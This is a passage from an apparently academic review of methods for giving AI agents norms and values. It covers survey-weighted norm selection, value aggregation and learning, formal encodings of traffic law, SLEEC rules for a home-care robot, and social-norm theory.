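The way the study sets its weights has a consequence that the paper does not mention. Let $n_R$ and $n_P$ be the numbers of religious and non-religious respondents, *n* their total, and $\bar a_R$ and $\bar a_P$ the average converted answers of the two groups. The score for a permission is

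$$\frac{n_R}{n}\,\bar a_R+\frac{n_P}{n}\,\bar a_P=\bar a$$

where $\bar a$ is the average answer of the whole country. Apart from small differences due to people who skipped a question, the score is therefore just the national average. If the researchers had divided the respondents by age or shoe size, they would have obtained the same scores and the same norms. The two values describe who holds which opinion, but they have no influence on the recommendation.

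The procedure thus permits an action if the average answer is above the middle of the scale, so it does not follow majority rule either. If six people in ten agree mildly that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples (0.5 each) and four disagree strongly (−1 each), the average is −0.1 and the program recommends a ban that most of them may not want.

The survey questions also fit the norms badly. Someone can doubt that homosexual couples are quite as good at parenting and still think the law should let them adopt. The divorce norms have a different problem, because they apply only to justified divorces. The Albanian score of −0.29 corresponds to an average answer of about 4.2 out of 10, which suggests that many Albanians think divorce is sometimes justified. The program nevertheless recommends a norm that forbids justified divorce, which would ban the divorces these people accept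 and have no effect in the eyes of those who think divorce is never justified.

### What people believe and what norms they should have

The survey grew out of questions of fact. According to *Turning a page in the history of European values research*, the scholars who founded the group behind it in 1978 had noticed the declining dominance of Christianity. They wanted to know whether Europeans shared common values and whether those values were changing. Serramia and colleagues use the answers for another purpose, since they advocate regulations that reflect citizens' value preferences. Their argument can be set out like this:

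1. A society's norms should serve the values of the people who live under them.
2. The survey shows what those values are and how much each one matters.
3. Among the candidates, the sound norm system with the highest score serves those values best.
4. The authority should therefore enact that norm system.

Better questions and weights might repair the second and third steps. The first step is a moral claim, which no survey can establish. It has some support, because people have a claim to shape the rules they live under, and the obvious alternative is for a designer to impose their own values.

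But the step treats "the people" as if the norm affected them all equally. The Albanian bans would restrict homosexual couples who want a child and people who want to leave a marriage, while most respondents would lose nothing. Rights exist partly to protect people from a majority that disapproves of how they live, and averaging opinions doesn't provide that protection. In the Czech Republic, where the score for permitting adoption is only 0.07, a small shift in opinion could turn the permission into a ban.

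A supporter of the method could add equality to the list of values, but if its weight came from the same survey, the majority could still outvote those who favor it. If groups are weighted by their shares, adding a third group of respondents would not change the score, because the average of the three groups is still the national average.

Another reply is to choose a definition that removes the problem. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) adopts one under which an aligned agent does what is morally required of it, as decided by an individual or a society. If society defines what is right, there is no gap between surveyed and justified values. But then a majority could never be mistaken about how to treat a minority, and people who came to regret an old law could not say that it had been wrong when they supported it.

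Using survey answers to set an agent's values differs from electing a parliament, although supporters can also point out that both put majority views into effect. Voters know that they are choosing a government, hear arguments beforehand and can change their minds at the next election, and in many countries courts limit what the winners may do. Someone who told an interviewer that religion mattered in her life had no idea that she was setting a weight in a decision about adoption. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* raises a related objection to work on language models, arguing that methods which purport to be pluralistic or collective can still lack democratic legitimacy.

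The most convincing reply is to remove norms that violate rights before the program starts, so that the survey is used only to choose among acceptable ones. But as with the ban on baggage scans, the hardest question, which norms violate rights, then has to be settled in advance by something other than the survey.

Within those limits, majority values are a reasonable guide, especially where the people who answer also bear the burden. For example, passengers who all go through the same baggage check are well placed to decide how long it may take. Even then, one survey settles the ranking only for a while. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, defines value alignment as an ongoing process that must balance the conflicting demands of different groups. It notes that a definition by Serramia and colleagues, which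 focuses on preferences among norms, seems far removed from the others in the literature.

### Combining value systems that differ

A national average is only one way to combine people's views. Lera-Leri and colleagues offer a family of rules with one adjustable number, *p*. Each person supplies a judgement of every action under every value, as well as a preference between 0 and 1 for each pair of values, where 0.5 means indifference. For a single judgement, the consensus *r* is the number that minimises

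$$U_p=\left[\sum_i w_i\,|r_i-r|^p\right]^{1/p}$$

where $r_i$ is person *i*'s judgement and $w_i$ is that person's influence. With *p* = 1, the rule minimises the total disagreement, which Lera-Leri and colleagues call the utilitarian solution. As *p* grows, large disagreements count for more. In the limit, *p* = ∞, the rule minimises the largest single disagreement, which they call egalitarian.

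Suppose an airport is considering a rule that passengers must take off headwear at the passport desk, and ten passengers rate the action against the value of respect. Nine regard it as ordinary courtesy and give it 0.6. The tenth covers her hair for religious reasons and gives it −1. All ten ratings count equally.

| Rule | Consensus | Distance from each of the nine | Distance from the tenth | Effect of the duty |
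|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 (the median) | 0.6 | 0 | 1.6 | Promotes respect |
| *p* = 2 (the average) | 0.44 | 0.16 | 1.44 | Promotes respect |
| *p* = ∞ (midway between the extremes) | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Demotes respect |

Under the first rule, the tenth passenger's answer has no effect. Under the last, her objection alone makes the duty count against respect, and it would do so even if 999 others disagreed with her, because only the two extreme judgements matter.

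The egalitarian rule protects whoever disagrees most, even if others have more to lose. If nine passengers gave 0.6 to letting wheelchair users go to the front of the queue and one impatient man gave it −1, the consensus would again be −0.2. The rule also rewards exaggeration. If the woman's honest judgement had been −0.4, reporting it would have made the consensus 0.1 and the duty would have counted as promoting respect, but she could have reversed that result by reporting −1. Choosing *p* therefore does not settle which interests deserve protection.

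Lera-Leri and colleagues combine the judgements first and the preferences between values separately. This can produce a consensus that leads to decisions most people reject. Suppose three people consider compulsory baggage scans:

| | Preference for safety over free movement | Scans judged by safety | Scans judged by free movement | Overall view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | −1 | 1 | Against |
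| Ben | 0 | 1 | −1 | Against |
| Carla | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | In favour |
| Consensus with *p* = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | In favour |

Ana cares only about safety and thinks the crowd at the scanner is itself a danger. Ben cares only about free movement and thinks scans slow people down. Two of the three people therefore oppose the scans. Yet for each value, two of the three judge the scans favourably, and the consensus is identical to Carla's view.

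### Several agreements instead of one

If no single consensus represents people well, a program can look for several. In Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues' method, each participant states a value system and how far they are willing to move from it. The program links two participants when each one's value system is within the other's limits. It then moves each person's value system step by step towards those of the people they are linked to, while still giving weight to their original views. Links can form or break during this process, and each group that remains connected reaches its own agreement. A participant whose limits are too narrow for any group stays alone.

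Moving costs a participant more on the values they care about. If a person's judgement is $x_i$ and their weight for the value is $w_i$, accepting *x* instead costs

$$\left(\frac{x-x_i}{1-w_i}\right)^2$$

In the paper's example, two friends both rate the safety of a private car at 3 out of 7. One gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.3. The penalty for accepting a rating of 4 is 6.25 for the first friend and about 2.04 for the second.

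Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on 876 participants in a consultation about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. With the narrowest limits they found 45 groups, many with a single member. As they widened the limits, the number of groups fell to eight, then three, then one. When there were eight groups, one group's favourite policy was to become the sustainable energy provider for the Netherlands, and another group ranked that policy last.

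The paper also reuses the European Values Study questions for 36 countries. At a middle setting, the countries split into a more religious bloc, mainly Eastern European countries plus Italy and Portugal, and a more permissive, mainly Western bloc. The paper reports that the religious bloc judges divorce and adoption more favourably, but this is probably a labelling error, because it contradicts both the Swedish and the Albanian figures.

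Participants ended up closer to their agreements than under a single consensus, but that is almost bound to happen when groups get smaller. Deciding what to do with several agreements is harder. A municipality could adopt different policies in different districts, as Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest, but passengers at one border gate need one set of rules. In the 36-country test, each country takes part as a single participant, so a minority within a country has no way to refuse.

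### Learning values from choices

Surveys are slow, and people may find it hard to put numbers on their values. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) instead learn the meaning of each value from comparisons and its weight from behaviour, though someone still has to supply the list of values.

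Their running example has two car routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability prefers the motorway, which totals −5.4 against −5.6 for the city route, because the fuel saved makes up for the lost time. If efficiency had strict priority, she would have to take the city route.

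To predict such choices, a program needs to know how far apart the routes are on each value, not only which is better. Experts therefore compare pairs of routes and state the strength of their preference as a number *y* between 0 and 1. If *A* and *A′* are the two routes' scores on a value, then

$$y=\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A}+e^{A'}}$$

The city route gets about 0.57 against the motorway for efficiency, which is a slight preference, and about 0.31 for sustainability. A neural network learns scores that reproduce these numbers.

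The second stage uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour the rewards that would explain it. The program guesses a driver's weights, calculates how someone with those weights would drive, compares this with what the driver does, and adjusts the weights until the two match.

The tests used simulated agents in two worlds. In the first, firefighters balance professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, against "proximity", meaning saving lives above all else. In the second, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned meanings gave the right preference in over 98 per cent of test comparisons for the firefighters and in all of them for the drivers. The program recovered the firefighters' weights almost exactly.

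The program was less accurate at estimating the drivers' weights. One simulated driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. It still predicted the right routes, because roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so different weights can lead to the same choices. The error would matter if someone used the estimated weights to choose norms. For example, if a proposed speed limit saved fuel but made trips longer, the estimates would wrongly count the fuel savings as a benefit to this driver on sustainability grounds.

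These results are also a best case. The program learned the weights with access to each simulated agent's full decision rule, whereas a real observer would have only a limited record of what someone did. The simulated agents also followed their values by design. Real passengers queue at the passport desk because the gate forces them to, and a program that treated this as a preference would overestimate how much they care about safety.

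*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to groups. Its program learns one shared meaning for each value and several sets of weights for the values. Each agent compares pairs of behaviours, once for each value and once overall. The program assigns every agent to the set of weights that best predicts its overall choices, improves the weights and meanings, and repeats. It also keeps collecting comparisons of behaviour that its current weights would produce, so that it learns about the choices that matter.

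| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated agents | 15 | 28 |
| Different sets of weights among them | 5 | 14 |
| Groups the program found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Overall preferences predicted correctly | 97% | 91% |
| Same, for an earlier algorithm not designed to find groups | 92% | 89% |
| Accuracy of the learned meanings | 95–97% | 75–89% |

In the car world, where a car balances reaching its destination against safety and comfort, a handful of groups predicted the choices of agents with 14 different sets of weights. The meaning of comfort was the least accurate, at 75 per cent. In some runs the program found two groups whose weights led to the same behaviour, so the number of groups can overstate how much people disagree in practice.

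Both papers assume that everyone understands the values in roughly the same way, and the simulations made this true by design. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues defend the assumption for fields such as medicine, while the journal paper on individual agents acknowledges that it may fail in multicultural societies. If religious Swedes and religious Albanians mean different things by religion, a program that learns one shared meaning would misrepresent at least one group. It could also mistake a disagreement about what a value means for a disagreement about how much it matters.

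## Vague words and exceptions in written public rules

Roads, parks and stations already have written rules. A designer who wants an agent to behave well in these places can translate the rules into logic instead of collecting people's values and choosing norms from scratch. Long before anyone tried this, lawyers and philosophers were arguing about how much a rule's wording can settle, with a park rule as their standard example.

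### No vehicles in the park

In a 1957 lecture, Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the easy cases depend on the rule's purpose. People know without thinking that a noisy car must stay out, because it would defeat the rule's purpose, whether that is quiet or the safety of pedestrians. He then asked about a Second World War truck in perfect working order that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary definition, but it would not endanger pedestrians.

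Fuller's other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. A passenger whose train is late nods off at three in the morning, sitting upright and snoring gently. Another man has brought a blanket and a pillow and settled down for the night, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. In the notation used for the park and the border, the law is

$$\langle \{\text{in station}\},\ \text{Prh}(\text{person}, \text{sleep}) \rangle$$

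A program that applies this norm finds the passenger guilty and clears the man with the blanket. Both verdicts are wrong if the law exists to keep benches free for travellers. Fuller suggests reading "sleep" as something like spreading out to spend the night. That gives better verdicts, but the program would have to detect from camera images whether someone intends to stay, which is much harder than detecting closed eyes.

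In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) describes the dispute between Hart and Fuller as partly about how much language and purpose each matter when someone applies a general rule. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he agrees with Hart that people can often apply the plain meaning of a rule without considering its purpose. He credits Fuller with capturing the American tradition in which judges may occasionally depart from that meaning.

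In *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida found that a rule's text and purpose both affected whether ordinary people thought someone had broken it, and that text mattered more. Moral purposes influenced people when the experiment encouraged quick judgements, while people in the more analytic conditions kept closer to the text. A designer who asks people to check a program's verdicts may therefore get different answers depending on how long they think.

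### What defeasible rules can fix

The park and the station combine difficulties that need different remedies.

| Difficulty | Example | What defeasible rules contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Vague terms | Overtaking at a "substantially higher" speed | Nothing, until somebody defines the term |
| Exceptions nobody listed | The memorial truck | A place to put the exception once somebody has thought of it |
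| Clashes between rules | A green light and a police officer signalling "stop" | A way to apply priorities once somebody has set them |

Defining every term precisely does not prevent unlisted exceptions. If "vehicle" means anything with wheels and an engine, the term is no longer vague, but it still covers the memorial truck. Philosophers call this exposure to unforeseen cases open texture. In *Closing In on Open Texture*, Thornton recounts Friedrich Waismann's argument that language necessarily has it.

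Traffic law should be relatively easy to encode, because drivers have to coordinate quickly and need concrete rules. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) cites a study by Prakken of the challenges that Dutch traffic law creates for AI. Dutch law settles many clashes explicitly: temporary signs override permanent ones, signs override the general rules, and a police officer's instructions override both. A program can apply this ordering directly. The ordinary rules on priority also clashed with the duty to give way during special manoeuvres such as reversing, until the Dutch Supreme Court settled the matter in 2002.

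Vague terms are harder to remove. Dutch drivers must keep right "as much as possible", which cannot mean driving against the kerb. A general clause also forbids anyone from endangering or hindering traffic. It overrides the specific rules when obeying them would be dangerous, and no priority order can determine when the clause applies.

*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* also describes work by Bhuiyan, who wrote the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, in a defeasible logic of obligations. Bhuiyan used simulated scenes to test whether the system could identify when overtaking was safe, and domain experts interpreted the simulations. The logic needed a separate model of the road to supply its facts, much as the taxi in the car park example needed counts-as rules.

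### Putting German traffic law into logic

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, split each German rule for roads with separate carriageways into a condition and a required behaviour. They then looked for exceptions elsewhere in the regulation and added the absence of each one to the condition. The ban on passing another vehicle on the right, for example, does not apply in dense traffic, in acceleration lanes, in lanes that split off from the main road, or on most roads in towns. Since an ordinary "if" condition can cover these listed exceptions, no defeasible logic is necessary.

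They used temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. Driving rules need these because overtaking is a sequence: one car is behind another, then beside it, then in front. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, used a version that can also measure durations. Slightly simplified, their rule for stop signs is

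$$\text{always}\left[\text{crosses the line at a stop sign}\rightarrow \text{earlier}\left(\text{stood still before the line for 3 seconds}\right)\right]$$

The formula contains no "ought". This is enough for checking recorded driving, because the formula is false whenever a driver breaks the rule, but it does not specify what the driver should do next.

The researchers had to interpret many phrases before they could encode the rules. Some of the numbers below come from *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, a companion paper on motorways by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues.

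| Term in the rules | Number chosen | Where |
|---|---|---|
| "Substantially higher" speed when overtaking | At least 10 km/h faster | Esterle and colleagues |
| Dense traffic | Eight or more vehicles within 20 metres | Esterle and colleagues |
| Queue of vehicles | Three or more vehicles ahead in the lane at 60 km/h or less | Motorway paper |
| "Slightly higher" speed when passing a queue on the right | Less than 20 km/h faster | Motorway paper |
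| Impeding the flow of traffic | At least 54 km/h below the highest speed allowed | Motorway paper |

The 10 km/h figure comes from a court ruling about lorries. Esterle and colleagues extended it to cars because they had no other figure. They found no usable legal value for dense traffic and had to choose one themselves.

These choices can change whether the same manoeuvre counts as lawful. Suppose the left lane of a motorway is moving at 50 km/h, with cars 30 metres apart, and a car in the right lane passes them at 60 km/h. In the motorway paper's encoding, the left lane is a queue and the passing car is only slightly faster, so it is driving lawfully. In Esterle and colleagues' encoding, fewer than eight vehicles are within 20 metres, so the traffic is not dense and the car has broken the ban on passing on the right. Both encodings are logically consistent interpretations of the same German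 regulation.

Esterle and colleagues also found a conflict between two rules that the regulation does not resolve. Traffic on a motorway's main carriageway has the right of way, but under the zip rule, where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let the others in one at a time. The regulation does not make the zip rule an exception to the right of way. If a driver refuses to let another in, the merging driver may not force their way in, and courts often divide the blame after a crash. A defeasible logic could give either rule priority, but the legislator has to decide which.

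The intersection paper covers stop signs, traffic lights, priority from the right, priority signs and left turns. It leaves out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and signals from police officers, and assumes a clear view of the whole junction. These simplifications are reasonable for a first set of rules, but they remove much of what makes a junction difficult. For example, the rules would not require a car to stop for an officer waving it down.

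### Checking the encodings against real driving

Researchers can partly test an encoding of a traffic rule against recordings of human drivers. Esterle and colleagues point out that if nearly every driver seems to break the rule, the encoding is probably wrong.

In the motorway paper, Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles, each recorded for several seconds. About 78 per cent kept to the speed limit, 63 per cent kept a safe distance, and only 37 per cent obeyed every rule tested. Every vehicle obeyed the rules on U-turns and emergency lanes, but only because none was ever in a situation where it could have broken them.

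The result for safe distance depends on the formula:

$$d=\frac{v_b^2}{2a_b}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_f}+v_b\,t$$

Here $v_b$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the cars behind and in front, $a_b$ and $a_f$ are how hard each can brake, and *t* is the reaction time of whoever drives the car behind. The paper assumes braking of 10 m/s² behind and 10.5 m/s² in front, and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the required gap is

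$$45-42.9+9\approx 11\text{ metres}$$

Esterle and colleagues assume a reaction time of one second. With the same braking, the required gap becomes 32 metres, so a driver who follows at 20 metres breaks their version of the rule but obeys the version that assumes 0.3 seconds. A reaction time of 0.3 seconds may suit a computer, but it is lenient for the human drivers in the recordings. More than a third of them still came closer than the 0.3-second version allows.

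Esterle and colleagues found that German drivers were too close to the car in front about 8 per cent of the time, and drivers in a Chinese recording about 4 per cent. Roughly a quarter of lane changes in both places left too little room for the car behind. These figures are not comparable with the 37 per cent of vehicles that broke the distance rule in the motorway paper, because that paper counts a vehicle even if it was too close only briefly.

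About 90 per cent of vehicles recorded at two German junctions obeyed the stop-sign rule. The others rolled through slowly or stopped on or just past the line. The 90 per cent figure overstates compliance because it includes vehicles that never faced a stop sign and so could not break the rule. Most of the recorded vehicles were in this group, so more than a fifth of those that did face a stop sign must have broken the rule.

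The recordings cannot show whether so many drivers break the law or the encodings are stricter than the law. A court might well excuse a driver who stopped for two seconds instead of three, since the researchers chose the three-second minimum themselves. If a car maker adopts such a number, though, inspectors can see which definition of "stop" the car uses and argue about it.

### Language models as translators

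Encoding a traffic code by hand takes a long time and has to be repeated whenever the law changes, so researchers have turned to language models. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to translate 20 rules about solid white lines into Prolog, a logic programming language. The rules come from German court decisions and show how courts refine the meaning of a simple road marking. One rule forbids a vehicle or its load to project over the centre line, but another allows a properly stored load to do so if it would otherwise endanger traffic on the right and does not endanger oncoming traffic.

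In the new method, the model identifies who may or may not do what and under which conditions, describes the scene in words, then writes the code and explains it. With these steps, the model translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly. When it was given 19 worked examples instead of these steps, it translated 12 correctly from ordinary English and 11 from more regimented English.

With 20 rules, a lead of three is small. The methods also failed on different rules. For 17 of the 20, at least one method produced a correct translation. The new method failed on a ban on crossing the left-hand edge line to park, which both simpler methods translated correctly. A designer would need an expert to tell which translation to trust. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so newer ones may well make fewer mistakes.

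Zin and colleagues report that the model often wrote a condition such as "safe distance" without defining it. This is faithful to the original rule, so a better translator would not remove the vagueness, and no car can use the condition until somebody supplies a number. The model also captured many exceptions that begin with "unless", but it did not reliably specify which of two conflicting rules prevails. It tended to translate rules such as "stop until the light turns green" into permanent bans, because the Prolog code had no way to express time.

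Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, using 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law. They trained a small language model to tag each provision with road, weather and traffic conditions. A provision applies when all its tags match the scene, just as the ban on cycling applied when "in park" and "crowded" were both on the list of facts. The model then turns the matching provisions into lists of what the car must and must not do.

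On a scale where 1 is perfect, the tags scored 0.80, compared with 0.51 for the best alternative. The derived duties scored 0.73 and the prohibitions 0.77, roughly double the best alternatives. The duty and prohibition scores measure how much the wording overlaps with human-written answers, so a requirement missing one crucial word could still score well.

The team also installed its system as a monitor in 20 autonomous vehicles at a Chinese driving competition. Of these, 85 per cent made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, and more than half failed to give way properly to road users such as pedestrians and emergency vehicles. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings. The organisers had designed the test scenes to provoke violations, so the figures do not describe ordinary driving. But crossing a double yellow line involves no vague term or unforeseen exception, so many of these failures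 did not result from the limits of logic.

*TrafficSignBench* (2026) provides automatic checks for 34 traffic signs and finds that driving software can comply poorly with signs even when it does well on standard measures such as collisions and destinations reached. *ROMAN* (2026) presents a tool that searches for situations in which driving software breaks Chinese traffic law, and one scene it generated contained 18 violations. For clear rules like these, encoding the law already helps by revealing violations that the standard measures miss.

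### When, then, unless

The most developed way to handle unlisted exceptions is to look for them systematically before the agent is deployed. Researchers led by a group at York write rules for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) requirements. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) credits the method for writing these rules to Townsend and colleagues in 2022. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues build a complete development process around this method in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026).

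Their example is a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The work starts with a list of what the robot can detect and do. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers, regulators and users then agree on the principles that matter, such as preventing harm and respecting autonomy. Since a robot cannot detect autonomy, they look for something observable that can stand in for it, in this case the person's assent, which the robot can check by voice. Finally they write rules that link events to responses:

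| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | It is mealtime | Tell the user within 10 minutes | The user is busy; then remind them later |
| R2 | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | |
| R3 | Someone is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | The person does not assent; then do not call for 4 minutes |

A rule can have several "unless" clauses, and the last one whose condition is true prevails. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* gives such rules a precise logical form, so that standard solvers can reason with them. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls the "unless" parts hedge clauses, which give a principle more or less weight depending on the context. In R3, safety is the reason for calling and autonomy is the reason for the exception.

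Two kinds of tool then check the rules. The first compares rules in pairs, including their timing, to find conflicts, where no robot could always obey both, and redundancies, where obeying one always means obeying the other. The second examines the whole set and can detect when the rules fail to prevent something harmful or are so strict that the robot cannot do its job. In a norm net, by contrast, the regulator has to draw every conflict by hand.

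The pairwise check finds that R2 and R3 conflict. Suppose the user falls, refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds one minute later. R2 requires a call by the end of the third minute, while R3 forbids one until the end of the fourth. In general, if the ban lasts *B* minutes and the alarm sounds *s* minutes after the fall, the robot cannot obey both rules when

$$s+2<B$$

With a four-minute ban, the conflict therefore arises if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. Calinescu and colleagues say three minutes, but their text and their list of rules give different lengths for the ban. They suggest cutting the ban to one minute, which works in theory because the deadline for a fire would then always come after the ban ends.

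The shorter ban is a poor compromise between the two values. Fires are rare, but the shorter ban would apply to every fall, so the robot would respect a user's refusal of help for only one minute. In a fire, it could still have to wait up to a minute before calling. Giving R2 priority would let the robot call at once in a fire and respect the refusal otherwise. The tool can show that two rules conflict, but people have to notice which solution sacrifices less.

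The whole-set check shows that the rules are also too restrictive for the robot's purpose. For example, an unconscious user does not assent, so R3 forbids the robot to call for help when the user needs it most. "Does not assent" was meant to mean refusal, but it also covers silence.

Somebody has to specify which outcomes to worry about before the tool can find gaps. R1, for instance, sets no time limit on reminding the user later, so a robot could comply with it while the user misses lunch. The tool can detect this only if somebody has listed a missed meal as a concern. It is very good at working out the consequences of what the experts thought of, but it cannot add anything they all missed.

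### Do the exceptions ever end?

R3 can be repaired by adding the clause "unless the person does not respond; then call". But the user may not respond because they are asleep on a mat or have taken out a hearing aid. Each repair adds a condition that can have its own exceptions.

Within a fixed model, this process ends. If the robot can distinguish *n* yes-or-no facts, there are at most $2^n$ situations, and a finite set of rules can assign a response to each. Ten facts give at most 1,024 situations, which a few well-chosen rules may cover. A checking tool can then prove that no conflict remains.

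But the proof holds only for the facts in the model. If the robot cannot detect a hearing aid, the rules cannot include an exception for one. Adding that ability doubles the number of situations, and the experts have to reconsider rules they had finished. So in an open world, the list of exceptions is complete only until someone finds a relevant fact that the model leaves out.

Legislators often use a general clause, like the Dutch ban on endangering traffic, to avoid an endless list of exceptions. A designer could similarly end every rule with "unless this would cause serious harm". The list of exceptions is then formally complete, but the agent has to decide for itself what counts as serious harm. A rule-writer who cannot foresee every case must either leave some exceptions out or word them vaguely.

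Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, propose representing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be true to a degree. This suits vague terms such as "crowded". A park with 48 people per hectare would be almost as crowded as one with 53, whereas a cutoff at 50 would put them in different categories. But a cyclist at the gate either rides in or does not, so somebody still has to decide how crowded the park must be for the rule to apply. Fuzzy logic does not help with the memorial truck, which is fully a vehicle.

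The method is still useful because most mealtimes and junctions are ordinary, and a rule that covers the common exceptions is much better than one that covers none. Calinescu and colleagues also accept that the experts may fail to find a stable set of rules and capabilities, and treat abandoning the robot as a legitimate result.

### When no clause fits

An agent may not detect that it has met an unlisted exception, because it applies whichever part of a rule matches the facts it has. Under R3, an unconscious user counts as not assenting, so the "unless" clause applies, and the robot does not call for help and records full compliance. The designer therefore needs a separate way to detect unusual situations, such as sensor readings unlike any in testing or a person objecting to the agent's actions.

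An agent that notices a conflict between values could ask someone how to resolve it. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman (2025) propose using exchanges between people and agents to resolve conflicts such as the one between safety and autonomy. A home robot can often ask the user again or phone a relative, but a car approaching an obstacle may not have time to ask anyone.

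Stopping is not always a safe alternative. Jian and colleagues mention reports that a Waymo taxi stopped illegally and blocked emergency crews, and that a Baidu taxi stopped inside a junction and caused long queues. Driving too cautiously can also break the law. In 2015, Californian police pulled over a Google car for holding up traffic at 24 miles per hour in a 35 zone.

The agent could also reason from the values behind the rule, like the car in the earlier example that crosses into the other lane to pass an obstacle, or ask a language model whether the rule's purpose covers the case. Either method would come closer to Fuller's idea of a good judge. But the written rule would no longer determine what the agent does, and inspectors could not predict its decisions from the rule, though allowing them to do so was a main reason for writing it down.

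A sensible fallback therefore depends on the place and on which mistakes people can undo. The care robot should call for help when a person on the floor does not answer, because a needless call does far less harm than a missed one. A car should slow down and leave the traffic lane where it can, but it should not stop on a railway crossing. Designers can write such fallbacks in advance even when they cannot foresee why an agent will need them. After using a fallback, the agent should report the case so that the people who wrote the rules can decide whether to add a clause for it.

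## Unwritten norms in public places

A designer who wants a robot to stop at red lights can start from a traffic code, but no such code covers how to queue for coffee, which side to take on a busy pavement or how close to stand to a stranger. People follow these norms largely because of what they expect of one another, so the designer has to learn those expectations before writing any rules.

### What the if-then rule leaves out

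Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, defines a social norm by the preferences and expectations of the people who follow it. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members meet two conditions:

1. They know that the rule exists and applies to this kind of situation.
2. They prefer to follow it, provided that they believe two further things. One is that enough other people follow it (the empirical expectation). The other is that enough other people expect them to follow it, and may punish them if they don't (the normative expectation).

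A norm can exist while nobody follows it, because people's preference for following it is conditional. The group follows the norm only when enough members also believe that the others are following it. In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso call this empirical expectation a first-order belief and the normative expectation a second-order belief.

In the notation used for the park and the border, the queuing norm is

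$$\langle \{\text{at a queue}\},\ \text{Obl}(\text{customer}, \text{wait for turn}) \rangle$$

This encoding records the rule and the situation, which Bicchieri's first condition covers, but nothing from her second. A designer could add "most people here are queuing" to the encoded norm's condition, since a camera can check that. Adding "most people here expect me to queue" is harder because no sensor detects what other people think.

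The omission matters because an agent's conduct can change what people expect. Suppose a robot and five people are waiting for a bus. Ana queues only if all five others do. Ben queues if at least four others do, Carla if at least three do, Dan if at least two do and Eva if at least one does. At first everyone queues. If the robot pushes in, Ana sees only four others queuing and stops. Ben then sees three and stops, and so on until nobody is queuing. Under the if-then rule, these are one violation by the robot and five more by the people, with no connection between them.

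Passing on a pavement is an easier case than queueing. Bicchieri counts traffic rules and etiquette as conventions, which people can follow without acting against their self-interest. Two people who meet head-on both want to avoid a collision, so a robot mainly needs to know which side people use there. In a queue, each person would gain by going first, and the norm lasts only while people expect others to wait their turn.

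The norm of keeping one's distance is harder to learn by watching because it is a prohibition. Bicchieri gives the examples of staring at a passer-by and touching someone you barely know while talking to them. Newcomers learn such bans by trial and error. An observer who never sees strangers touch cannot tell whether touching is forbidden or people just don't want to do it.

Social norms also change without anyone repealing them. *A systematic review of norm emergence in multi-agent systems* (Cordova, Taverner and colleagues, 2024) describes how bowing in Japan began as a courtly gesture of respect and became an obligation, so that failing to bow draws deep disapproval. A designer who writes down a norm therefore has to keep checking that people still hold it.

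### When people accept queue-jumping

"Do not cut the line" looks like one of the simplest unwritten rules to encode. In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) tested it with 25 short stories about someone who wants to jump a queue, with 12 set at a deli, seven outside a single bathroom and six at airport security. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read the stories for one place and answered yes or no to whether jumping the queue was acceptable.

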